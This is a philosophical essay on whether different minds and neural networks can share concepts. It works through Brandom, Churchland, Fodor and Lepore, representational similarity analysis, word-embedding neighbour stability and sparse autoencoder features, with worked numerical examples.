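An observer who sees that the hunter's "deer" is a horse can use his beliefs to predict that he will raise his rifle, and her own to predict what he will hit. She can also learn from him that the horse is lame, by replacing his "that deer" with "that horse" before she draws her conclusion. If she points out that the animal is wearing a bridle, he loses his entitlement to call it a deer and ought to take the claim back.

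She can report his belief in two ways. "He believes that the animal is a deer" gives it in his terms, while "He believes of a horse that it is a deer" uses her own belief to say which animal he has in mind. Brandom thinks we understand what it is to talk about something by understanding reports of the second kind. So he tries to explain reference through scorekeeping, whereas Fodor starts with reference.

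On this account, the farmer and the hunter can communicate without first having the same idea in their heads, because each can work out what a remark implies from either point of view. Brandom compares this to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who take different steps but are doing one dance.

Brandom adds that people share a concept when the same norms bind them. Somebody who calls a coin copper is committed to its melting at 1084 °C, even if she has never heard of melting points, just as a move in a game can have consequences that the player doesn't foresee. He calls what she thinks follows her conception, and reserves "concept" for what really follows. The farmer and the zoologist therefore have different conceptions of vixens but the same concept. The farmer's inference about the barn doesn't give her a different concept, because what follows about a local vixen, given where the foxes actually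 live, is the same for both women, although only the farmer knows it.

### Does scorekeeping presuppose shared meaning?

The farmer could translate "deer" as "horse" because she assumed that the hunter meant what she means by "limping" and "wall". But if all his inferences help fix what his words mean, she can't assume that those words match hers either. The crude similarity score failed for the same reason.

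Brandom replies that the two speakers at least share the sounds of words. The farmer can pair the hunter's sounds with hers so that their patterns of inference agree as far as possible. These patterns can include what each of them says on seeing something and does after hearing something. If the patterns agree only in part, her understanding of him is partial.

Fodor and Lepore answer that shared sounds are no help if the other person speaks Latin. This objection seems weak, because a pairing could match "vulpes" with "fox" if the two words occupied similar places in the pattern. Their objection to Brandom's description of the pattern is stronger. He says both speakers have something in common because they apply "electron" to lightning and avoid a live wire. But someone can say a word during a storm without applying it to the lightning, or not touch a wire without avoiding it. To describe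 people as applying a word or avoiding a wire, we must already credit them with meanings and intentions. If we instead record only their sounds and movements, we need a reason to think that a match in those records amounts to shared meaning. Fodor and Lepore say nobody has explained similarity of meaning any better than identity of meaning.

Fodor and Lepore also think that Brandom has confused two questions. He borrows his account of matching from Donald Davidson, who asked what evidence would allow an outsider to work out the meaning of a foreign language. But communication takes place between people who already share a language, and Fodor and Lepore think a theory of communication should explain how these people use that language to exchange information.

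Brandom's appeal to common norms doesn't rely on similarity, because one norm for "deer" binds both the farmer and the hunter, however different their beliefs. But he has to explain what makes it the same norm. The natural answer is that they speak the same language, but it is disputed whether he can explain that without assuming shared meanings. Fodor and Lepore also take Brandom to hold that only someone who already has a language can investigate anything. If so, they argue, a child can't learn her first language by investigating the community's norms.

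### Language models and public norms

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories based on truth or reference. A text-only model's output depends on what people write and how they rate its answers. If we replaced every "Apples are red" in its training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably describe apples as rainbow-coloured. They also argue that it learns to go from "apple" to "fruit" directly from usage, without applying a rule of logic to a stored premise that all apples are fruit.

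Arai and Tsugawa use the same point against Fodor and Lepore's argument about brown cows. A model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, and nothing in the text marks one as true by meaning and the other as true because of the facts. This shows less than they suggest, because people also learn both kinds of sentence from other people's talk, yet give up one much more readily than the other. Experiments could test whether a trained model treats the two alike, but Arai and Tsugawa report none.

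Arai and Tsugawa look to reinforcement learning from human feedback for norms. People compare a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to give answers that score well. Arai and Tsugawa regard a poor rating as a kind of sanction, which marks an answer as something the model ought not to have said.

Language models don't fully fit Brandom's theory, as Arai and Tsugawa partly acknowledge. A text-only model can't follow the language-entry rules for "red". Arai and Tsugawa say that such a model fits only a narrower theory, limited to inferences among sentences. Brandom accepts that theory for logical words but not for words like "red". Models that also process images might fit his own theory. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether a model is the kind of rational agent that Brandom's theory is about, and how a theory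 of whole propositions applies to a network that computes with continuous vectors.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that taking part in norms is different from being used by people who do. A model doesn't understand a reward as a reason, can't consider whether to reject it, and isn't responsible for what it says. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that a system's outputs can lead its readers to keep score even though the system keeps no score itself. If a chatbot had made the hunter's remark, the farmer could have worked out its implications in the same way.

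We can test part of this by asking a model what the hunter expects to happen and what will actually happen. A model that reliably distinguished the two would have some of the skill that Brandom describes. But *A Categorical Analysis* also requires conscious agency and responsibility, which correct answers alone wouldn't establish.

If models can be bound by norms, two of them can easily share a concept. People could hold both to the same standards for "vixen", whatever their internal differences. But this applies only to words that people use and correct in public. Nobody makes assertions with the latents inside a network, so we have no public norms for judging whether a latent in one network matches a latent in another.

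## Churchland's proposal to compare positions in activation space

No public norms cover the states inside a neural network, so matching those states across two networks requires comparing the networks directly. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested a way to do this. His exchange with Fodor and Lepore, which ran through most of the 1990s, was the first sustained debate about whether different neural networks can share a concept.

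Churchland's view, which Fodor and Lepore called state-space semantics, identifies a concept with a position or region in a network's activation space. Training divides the space into regions. *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth 2019) adapts a diagram from Churchland in which the prototype of a concept lies at the centre of its region. A typical vixen would produce activity near the centre of the VIXEN region, and an odd-looking one near the edge. Nearby positions represent similar things, so two thinkers don't need exactly the same concept, as long as their concepts have similar positions.

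Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list findings that support the view. People largely agree about which things are similar, they identify a word faster after a related word, and they treat some members of a category as better examples than others. We would expect all of this if the mind stored similar things close together.

In Churchland's simplified example, a network places faces in a three-dimensional space, where one dimension might be nose width. A face's position on that dimension represents how wide its nose is. Likewise, placing VIXEN at the far end of a dimension for being female means that the thinker infers "female" from "vixen". A position in such a space is therefore a kind of inferential role, written as a list of numbers.

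### Similar in what respect?

In the early 1970s Nelson Goodman argued that we learn almost nothing from calling two things similar unless we say in what respect, because any two things are alike in some way. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, rely on the same point to argue that similarity of content couldn't replace identity of content even if we knew how to measure it. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make "Nixon is dead" true. If "is dead" expressed a range of properties that resemble being dead, we could no longer say what would make the sentence true. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to diamonds as they can, but someone who wants a diamond won't be content with an imitation. A landscape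 with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without, and Fodor and Lepore observe that much of the purpose of cognition is to respond differently to similar situations.

These examples show that similarity is useless unless we specify the respect in which things are similar, but the dimensions of a state space do specify this. In a space with a dimension for danger, the two landscapes could be far apart. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, adds that defenders of similarity don't have to give up identity. They can say that a perfect match would be identity of content, and use similarity to explain behaviour because perfect matches don't occur in practice. How well this works depends on whether they can justify the dimensions.

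### Choosing the dimensions

Fodor and Lepore questioned how the dimensions are chosen in their 1992 book and restated their objections in a 1999 paper. If we replace nose width with body weight as a dimension in a space of faces, distances in the space will no longer predict which faces look alike. We could describe the typical apple by its place in a space of colours, or typical red by its place in a space of fruits, and the geometry doesn't determine which is right. Giving every concept its own dimension would avoid the choice, but then the space wouldn't represent how concepts are related. Fodor and Lepore suspect that Churchland tacitly allowed only sensory dimensions, which they regard as an implausible form of empiricism.

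The farmer's inference about the barn raises the same difficulty. Whether it is part of her concept VIXEN depends on whether the space has a dimension for distance from her barn, and spaces with and without that dimension are both perfectly good.

The dimensions also need content of their own. If VIXEN gets its content from its position on the dimension for FEMALE, FEMALE can't get its content from its relation to VIXEN. Placing FEMALE in a further space only raises the same question about the dimensions of that space. Churchland seems to have accepted that the dimensions get their content from causal relations to things in the world. But Fodor and Lepore ask why, if a causal relation to red things is enough to give RED its content, a causal relation to dogs isn't enough for DOG. If it were, positions in the space would play no part in fixing content.

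Finally, distance isn't defined between points in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, such as (2, 5) and (2, 5, 4). In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept NEBRASKA has a position on a dimension that the second person's space lacks. To ignore that dimension, we would have to decide that the belief about Guadalajara doesn't help to make the concept what it is. Fodor and Lepore doubt that we can justify that decision without the analytic/synthetic distinction that Quine rejected.

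Sharing the dimensions wouldn't be enough either, because people may give them different weights. Two people may both have a dimension for literacy, while one thinks it matters only for judging philosophers and the other only for judging engineers. We can't tell from the geometry how different this makes their concepts.

### Distances instead of positions

In a 1998 paper that Shea quotes, Churchland answered that a point's content depends on its "spatial position relative to all of the other contentful points" and its causal relations to stable features of the environment, not on its position relative to the axes. Similarly, we can check whether two maps of a county agree by comparing the relative distances between villages, even if the maps use different grids and scales. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) draws the same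 distinction between absolute positions and relative distances for models of word meaning.

Churchland took the idea from Laakso and Cottrell. Researchers already used cluster analysis, which sorts a network's activations into a tree according to how close together they are. In a network that learned to pronounce English text, for example, the tree separated vowels from consonants. But researchers could only compare two such trees by eye. Laakso and Cottrell wanted a number, and they proposed to get one in three steps:

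1. Show both networks the same stimuli, and record the activation of the hidden layer, which lies between input and output, for each one.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activations. With m stimuli, this gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

A correlation of 1 means that the distances in the two networks rise exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relation.

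Suppose we show four colours to network A, which has two hidden units, and to network B, which has three:

| Stimulus | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| maroon | (0, 0) | (9, 1, 2) |
| pink | (3, 0) | (15, 7, 5) |
| navy | (0, 4) | (1, 5, 10) |
| sky blue | (3, 4) | (7, 11, 13) |

We can measure the distance from maroon to navy within each network, but not the distance from maroon in A to maroon in B. The distance from maroon to navy is √(0² + 4²) = 4 in A and √(8² + 4² + 8²) = 12 in B. The next table gives all six pairwise distances for A, B and a network C, which has maroon at (0, 0), navy at (3, 0), pink at (0, 4) and sky blue at (3, 4).

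| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| maroon, pink | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| maroon, navy | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| maroon, sky blue | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| pink, navy | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| pink, sky blue | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| navy, sky blue | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Every distance in B is three times the matching distance in A, so the correlation is 1. The colours form a rectangle in both networks, but B's rectangle is larger and tilted in a space with an extra dimension. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or enlarging the whole arrangement does not change the correlation.

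Network C puts maroon closer to navy than to pink, so it groups the colours by darkness, whereas A groups them by hue. To correlate the two networks' distances, we first subtract the average distance, which is 4 in both, from each entry. This leaves −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 for A and 0, −1, 1, 1, −1, 0 for C. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 2. The squares in each list add up to 4, so the correlation is 2/4, or 0.5.

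### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that they trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. An instrument had measured the light from each sample at many wavelengths. They gave this information to the networks in four encodings, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species:

| Encoding | What the network receives for each sample |
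|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings, as numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | the same readings, as 96 binary digits |
| Gaussian | the same readings, each as a bump of activity spread over five units |
| Sequential | only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627 |

The sequential encoding contains no measurements of light. A network can still learn something from it because the list was sorted by colour, starting with 115 reds and then 120 yellows.

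In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units but with different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding ended up with very similar arrangements of the samples, with correlations all above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between these networks and the sequential ones.

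Some of this agreement was present before training. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, so agreement between the networks trained on them is unsurprising. The binary inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the other two, so training brought those networks closer together. The sequential encoding is a harder test because its inputs were almost unrelated to the rest.

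The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Laakso and Cottrell used all 61 original readings for the real encoding and a slightly different version of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different widths was 0.934 for both encodings. The hidden layers hadn't simply copied their inputs, since their average correlation with the input patterns was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

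So a network with three hidden units can arrange colours in almost the same way as a network with ten. But the correlation between networks with different encodings was now only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was most likely because they had trained the networks for less time, though they report no test of this. Their claim that creatures with different senses can represent the world alike therefore depends on the first experiment. The second shows that networks can learn to give the same samples the same labels and still arrange them quite differently.

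Later work also found that agreement depends on the task. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wide range of networks. Those that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements, which matched human judgements of colour. Networks that categorised faces could differ in their arrangements, which didn't always reflect which faces people find similar. Perhaps the light from colour samples already puts them in a rough order, while a network can learn to tell faces apart without putting similar ones close together.

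### Neural and semantic dimensions

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had answered a different question from theirs. They had asked how people whose spaces have different semantic dimensions could have similar concepts. A semantic dimension represents a property, such as the width of a nose. But Churchland had praised Laakso and Cottrell's method for finding similarities despite differences in neural dimensions, each of which corresponds to one neuron. On their view, the method at most explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compare this to explaining how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, which has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

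A physicalist might hope to infer similar contents from similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore say that Churchland needs an argument for this inference when the brain states merely correspond under some mapping, and that he doesn't give one. Even if two people in exactly the same type of brain state must be thinking the same thing, it doesn't follow that two people whose brain states only correspond are thinking the same thing.

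They support this with an example about rocks. Suppose my space has only three semantic dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours also has a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our ROCK concepts have the same position on the three dimensions we share, but it would be strange to conclude that we have similar concepts of rocks. Agreement on some dimensions doesn't guarantee agreement overall. Similarly, Homer's concept of water may have matched ours as far as it went, but ours belongs to a theory he had never heard of.

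Shea thinks the objection fails because it treats each hidden unit as a semantic dimension. He proposes that the vehicles of content are clusters of nearby activations. Two networks can form the same clusters with different numbers of units, and adding a unit needn't add a belief. He seems right about that, and the second experiment supports him. But it is hard to sustain the charge that Fodor and Lepore confuse units with properties, since they accuse Churchland of the same confusion. The example about rocks concerns properties, and the number of hidden units doesn't affect it.

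The two sides are closer than they appear. Shea uses distances to identify clusters, but he doesn't think the distances between clusters are part of their content. On his view, a cluster represents, roughly, a property that its samples share and that matters for the network's task. Two networks could therefore have clusters with the same content in different arrangements. When networks give the same outputs for the same samples, a high correlation is good evidence of shared content, but a low correlation doesn't rule it out. So we can keep the method of comparing positions while giving up the claim that a concept's relative position makes it the concept it is.

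A simple case shows why that claim should be rejected. Suppose a network sorts foxes and dogs by species and sex. It could place a vixen at (0, 0), a male fox at (3, 0), a female dog at (0, 4) and a male dog at (3, 4). Network A gives the same positions to maroon, pink, navy and sky blue, so the distances match perfectly. The two networks share a structure, but nobody would say they share any concepts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues more generally that structural correspondences are too common to fix content by themselves. At a minimum, the system has to use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task.

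Churchland could reply that his view also requires causal relations to the environment, and that maroon paint and vixens affect the networks differently. Laakso and Cottrell rely on such relations too, because they label each activation with the stimulus that produced it. But then the causal relations determine which point represents maroon, and Fodor and Lepore can ask again why we also need the distances.

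### The choice of stimuli

Using the same stimuli for both networks prevents us from matching one network's representations of paint with the other's representations of foxes, but it doesn't show what either network represents. Suppose we compare two networks using photographs from the farm, and the barn appears in every photograph of a vixen and in no others. One network might respond to the vixen and the other to the barn, yet the distances between activations could be the same in both. Adding a photograph of a vixen in an open field would reveal the difference. We therefore have to choose stimuli that distinguish "x is a vixen" from "x lives near my barn".

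The same applies to the disagreement about rocks. If we test only with rocks, and you regard all rocks as equally animate, then all your points have the same value on the extra dimension. This leaves the distances between them unchanged, so your arrangement still matches mine, and the disagreement appears only when we include turtles.

Adding stimuli can also hide a difference. Networks A and C differ on whether maroon is closer to pink or to navy, and the correlation between their distances is 0.5. Suppose we add a photograph of a fox, and each network uses another hidden unit to place it 20 units from all four colours. The correlation rises above 0.99, although the distances between the colours haven't changed, because the four large distances, which are the same in both networks, outweigh the six small ones. A high correlation may therefore mean only that two networks match on the broadest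 distinctions in the test.

The correlation also describes the whole layer, and Shea notes that it can't compare one cluster with another. Laakso and Cottrell's 627 samples form 196,251 pairs, and any single sample appears in only 626 of them. Two networks could place that sample completely differently relative to the others and still have a high correlation.

These problems also apply to later versions of the method. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing brain activity, behaviour and computational models without first matching a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers now use many such measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says there are too many competing ones. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that comparing distances in this way can mislead researchers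 about the mechanisms inside the systems.

Even if we compared the networks on every possible stimulus, we would still have to choose which differences count. Calvo Garzón objects that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, will almost certainly arrange the stimuli differently. If every difference counted, no two independently trained networks would share a concept, the same consequence that made whole inferential roles unusable. If only some differences count, we have to say which stimuli matter and how closely the distances must agree. Still, an experimenter can add a photograph of a vixen in a field to the stimuli without knowing what any hidden unit represents, so the method lets her look for differences without assuming in advance that the two networks share any concepts.

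## Word neighbours and component features in language models

Language models come with an obvious set of stimuli for comparing them, the words of the language, whereas to compare two networks on photographs we have to choose the photographs. Any two models trained on English text share most of their words. A model represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in the model's space. On one account of how these vectors capture meaning, a word's meaning consists in its relations to the words nearest to it in that space. On a rival account, the vector is a sum of simpler meanings, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find. The first account is a form of holism, while the second might revive the analytic inferences that Quine rejected.

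### Meaning from neighbours

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The simplest way to build them is to take a large body of text, called a corpus, and count how often each word occurs near every other. Grindrod and colleagues give a toy example:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
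| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a word's vector. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. To calculate it, we multiply the rows entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "dog" and "cat" this gives 2,714/(91.9 × 48.2), or about 0.61, and for "cat" and "bird" only about 0.06. "Dog" and "cat" are similar mostly because both occur near "paws", which doesn't require them to occur near each other.

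Word2vec, a method from 2013, trains a small neural network to predict a missing word from the words around it. The hidden layer has perhaps 300 units, and a word's vector is the list of its connection strengths to those units. The networks behind current chatbots start from similar vectors and adjust each one to its context, so "glass" gets different vectors in "a glass of wine" and "a glass door".

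Fodor and Lepore asked Churchland which properties should serve as the dimensions of his space, and why. In a Word2vec space no dimension stands for a property such as the width of a nose, so nobody has to choose the properties. We still have to choose the number of dimensions, and the choice matters because two words that are close in one space may be far apart in a space with one more dimension. Grindrod and colleagues treat the number as a setting to adjust by experiment. We can try different numbers and see which model does best on standard tests, such as judging whether two sentences are similar in meaning or whether one entails the other.

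To compare spaces with different dimensions, they adopt what they call the differential view of meaning. On this view, two spaces represent a word similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. A list of neighbours contains no coordinates, so the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers already rely on such lists. William Hamilton and colleagues, for example, built spaces from texts of different periods, aligned them, and checked the result partly by seeing whether the neighbours of "awful" reflected its known shift from "impressive" to "terrible".

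The differential view also avoids the circularity that ruled out the crude similarity score, because we match neighbours by spelling, which we can check without knowing what the words mean. But this limits the comparison to systems with a common vocabulary, and words with the same spelling can differ in meaning. If "glass" mostly means a material in one corpus and a drinking vessel in the other, it will still count as a shared neighbour of "bottle".

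### Adding text to a corpus

According to the instability objection, any change in a holistic system changes the meaning of everything in it. Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability, which is change in a word's coordinates, from differential instability, which is change in the word's position relative to other words. Rotating a whole space gives every word new coordinates but leaves the distances between words unchanged. They argue that only differential instability could interfere with communication, and they built two pairs of models to measure how much of it occurs.

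The first pair used simple counts from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. For every word, they counted the words that occurred within ten places on either side, then listed its nearest neighbours. Next they added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and repeated the procedure.

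"Know" kept the same nine neighbours in the same order, beginning with "understand", "it", "see" and "think". The story added only 3 uses of the word to the novel's 1,405. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. Its closest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

They trained the second pair of models with Word2vec. One model was trained on a random sample of 372,194 Wikipedia articles, with about 143 million words. The other was trained on the same sample plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 1,763 articles and 21 million words, increasing the word count by about 15%. The word "atomism" appears 662 times in the Stanford articles and 9 times in the Wikipedia sample, while "can" is common in both.

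| Word | Text added | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| know | Hemingway's story | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| glass | Hemingway's story | 0 of 9 |
| can | philosophy encyclopedia | 10 of 10, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | philosophy encyclopedia | 7 of 10 |

So not every addition to a corpus changes every word's neighbours. The neighbours of words in frequent and consistent use change less, and we would want a model to register the large change in "glass", because Hemingway uses the word for something else. Grindrod and colleagues expect neighbours to become more stable as the corpus grows, since even a rare word like "atomism" lies among words whose positions are well settled. That may be why "atomism" kept seven of its neighbours although its uses rose more than seventyfold.

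All the cosine similarities for "know" changed slightly. For example, its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. This is a small amount of differential instability, because cosine similarity is a relation between words and doesn't change when the space is rotated. Grindrod and colleagues instead describe it as a shift in the point that the word occupies, which would make it absolute instability. The meaning of "know" stayed exactly the same only if we go by the list of neighbours and ignore how near they are.

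There is independent evidence that different models agree more about neighbours than about distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected several similarity measures for their tendency to give larger networks higher scores. After the correction, image models and text models still agreed substantially on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, first gave full credit whenever two models chose the same neighbour, then applied increasingly strict rules that reduced the credit the more the models disagreed about its distance. More capable models agreed more under the first rule, but both the agreement and this trend weakened as the rules became stricter.

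These results concern whole captions, images and videos, not single words, but they suggest that comparing lists of neighbours is a better way to find something models share than comparing exact distances. They don't show that neighbours fix meaning. If we decided that neighbours fix meaning because models agree about them, it would be no surprise to find that models share meanings.

The comparison with the philosophy encyclopedia has a further weakness, because training Word2vec involves chance. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained it three times on the same arts articles from the New York Times, changing only the random starting point. On average, two of the models shared four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international", and only "metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists. Their corpus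 was far smaller than the one from Wikipedia, so we can't apply the figure directly. But without repeated runs on the same text, we can't tell whether "atomism" lost three neighbours because of the new articles or by chance.

Wendlandt and colleagues also found that a word's frequency explains less of its stability than we might expect. Rare words were unstable and very common ones stable, but words in between varied widely. One of the best predictors of stability was how early a word first appeared in the training text, which has nothing to do with its meaning.

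Both experiments also compare a corpus with a larger one that contains it. This is a fair model of one person hearing some new sentences, and it gives a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody could change their mind about anything without changing what all their words mean. But neither the farmer nor the zoologist has heard most of what the other has, so modelling them would require two corpora with little or no text in common. Wendlandt and colleagues made comparisons of this kind and found that words kept fewer neighbours when the two models were trained on different kinds of text.

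### Similar use is not inference

The nearest neighbours of "can" in the first Wikipedia model are "could", at 0.91, and "must", at 0.89. But people don't infer "You must leave" from "You can leave". The words are neighbours because they fit the same places in sentences, as words with opposite meanings often do. For this reason, *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) corrects word vectors after training, using information about synonyms and antonyms that the vectors lacked.

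Cosine similarity is also the same whichever word we start with, but inference generally isn't symmetrical. We can infer "mammal" from "vixen" but not "vixen" from "mammal". Lists of nearest neighbours can be asymmetrical too, since "fox" may be among the ten words nearest to "vixen" even when ten other words are nearer to "fox" than "vixen" is. But that asymmetry depends on how crowded the space is around each word, not on whether one word can be inferred from the other.

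In *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, Westera and Boleda (2019) accept that word vectors don't capture entailment, but deny that this is a defect. They argue that the vector for "cat" is abstracted from occurrences of the word, not from cats. It represents a concept of the word "cat", which includes how people use the word and might include that it rhymes with "hat". The concept CAT includes having fur and four legs. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" doesn't entail being the word "animal". In their view, vectors can fully account for what expressions mean, because reference and entailment belong to what speakers mean when they use the expressions on a particular occasion.

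This defence may well work for the meanings of expressions, but it makes vectors less useful for deciding when two systems share a concept. If Westera and Boleda are right, two models with identical neighbours for "vixen" have the same information about the word, but we would still have to find out whether either has the concept VIXEN.

The barn example shows how much word neighbours differ from inferences. In the farmer's diary, "barn" often occurs near "vixen", so a model built from the diary would place "vixen" closer to other words that occur near "barn", such as "hen". In a corpus of 143 million words, the diary would have almost no effect, but only because its sentences would be rare. Nothing would mark them as expressing a belief about vixens rather than the meaning of the word. Frequency may be a poor guide to that distinction, since people probably write that foxes are cunning more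 often than they write that foxes are mammals.

### Meaning as a sum of features

Word2vec also provided early evidence for the rival account. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Similar sums work for "uncle" and "aunt" or "boy" and "girl", which suggests that the space has a direction for gender. In a model built from twentieth-century novels, Grindrod and colleagues found that "shirt" minus "arms" plus "legs" gives "trousers".

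SAEs find thousands or even millions of such directions. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether these directions support what he calls the feature composition view, that a word's meaning in a language model is a combination of features. The meaning of "king" might combine *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* and *large* from the vector for "lion" and add *cuddly* and *soft*.

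If this were right, it would offer a solution to the selection problem. Suppose the vector for "vixen" in some model is the sum of directions for *fox* and *female*. The inferences from "vixen" to "fox" and to "female" would then be constitutive because their conclusions correspond to parts of the word's meaning, but the inference to "lives near my barn" would not be. Similarly, *animal* could be the hidden part of "cow" that the argument about brown cows needed.

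The idea is much older than neural networks. *Structure of a Semantic Theory* (Katz and Fodor, 1963) proposed a form for theories of meaning in natural languages, in which word meanings are analysed into more basic ones. Fodor later became the best-known critic of such theories. The philosopher David Pitt traces the widespread scepticism about them in cognitive science to "Against Definitions", a 1980 paper by Fodor and three colleagues.

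Fodor relied partly on Quine's attack on analyticity. He also pointed out that few attempts to define words other than "bachelor" and "vixen" have succeeded, and that there is little evidence that children first learn basic concepts and then build complex ones from them.

Grindrod thinks a defender of features can respond to all of these. As Noam Chomsky has argued, whether there are analytic truths may be an empirical question, and SAEs might provide the evidence. Philosophers may have failed to find definitions because they assumed that one meaning either is or isn't part of another, whereas a feature can contribute to a vector more or less strongly. Studies of children give features little support, but training a model on huge amounts of real language and examining it is a new source of evidence.

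An SAE rebuilds a model's activation by adding latents together, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this doesn't show the latents are components of meaning. If we print every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips will be identical, so we can assemble a large number of words from a small collection of strips. Words that share a strip do have a property in common, but it comes from how we printed and cut them, and we can learn nothing from it about what they mean.

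The analogy is fair about the arithmetic, since a different SAE could rebuild the same activation from different components. But many latents are easy to interpret, while strips of paper don't usually have meanings of their own. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a latent that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, their model Claude kept talking about the bridge and even claimed to be it. Grindrod accepts that interpretable latents give the view some support, so the question is whether what they represent could be the parts of word meanings.

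### The residuum of "red"

Fodor's further objection was what he called the residuum problem. Anything red is coloured, so a theory that explains entailments by parts of meanings should include *coloured* in the meaning of "red". The other part, the residuum, would be whatever distinguishes red from the other colours, and as a part of the meaning it should be a meaning too. But it is hard to see how anything could have the property that distinguishes red from blue without being coloured. If nothing could, the residuum would pick out red things by itself and *coloured* would be redundant. Fodor concluded that the residuum "doesn't seem to be a possible meaning".

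"Vixen" doesn't have this problem, because removing *fox* leaves *female*, which applies to many other animals. That may be why "vixen" is one of the few words with a good definition.

Adding and subtracting vectors doesn't solve the problem. We can subtract any latent from an activation and always get another activation, but we still need to say what the new one means. Grindrod points out that the problem is worse because latents vary in strength. If *royal* is part of "king", we can halve its strength, and it isn't clear what a half-royal king would be.

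He doesn't endorse any response to the problem. One possible response is that "red" has no parts and a separate rule takes us from "red" to "coloured". This seems reasonable, but then some constitutive inferences don't come from parts, and we need another way to distinguish the rule for "coloured" from the farmer's rule about the barn.

### Four features on "growing"

Grindrod then looks at the features that SAEs actually find. In the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, the narrator describes "growing grim about the mouth". Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a very small language model, and for the word "growing" in this sentence only four of them contribute noticeably:

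| Researchers' label | Strength, as % of the latent's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | 45.44 |
| words predicting me, myself or I | 15.02 |
| word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| physical or body-related verbs | 8.29 |

Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually tidy, which should favour the feature composition view. The four latents do describe the role of "growing" in the sentence. But a traditional analysis would break "grow" into something like *become* and *larger*, whereas here one latent stands for the whole word and the others represent its grammar and surroundings. The first latent leaves little meaning for the others to supply, much as *coloured* adds nothing to the residuum of "red".

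Grindrod examined a larger sample, 25 latents drawn at random from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Some of them responded to mentions of salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries, and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. These are far too specific to be the elements from which other meanings are made. Anthropic has since trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents, many more than there are words in English. An SAE of that size can give every word several latents of its own, so its training need not produce a small set of basic meanings.

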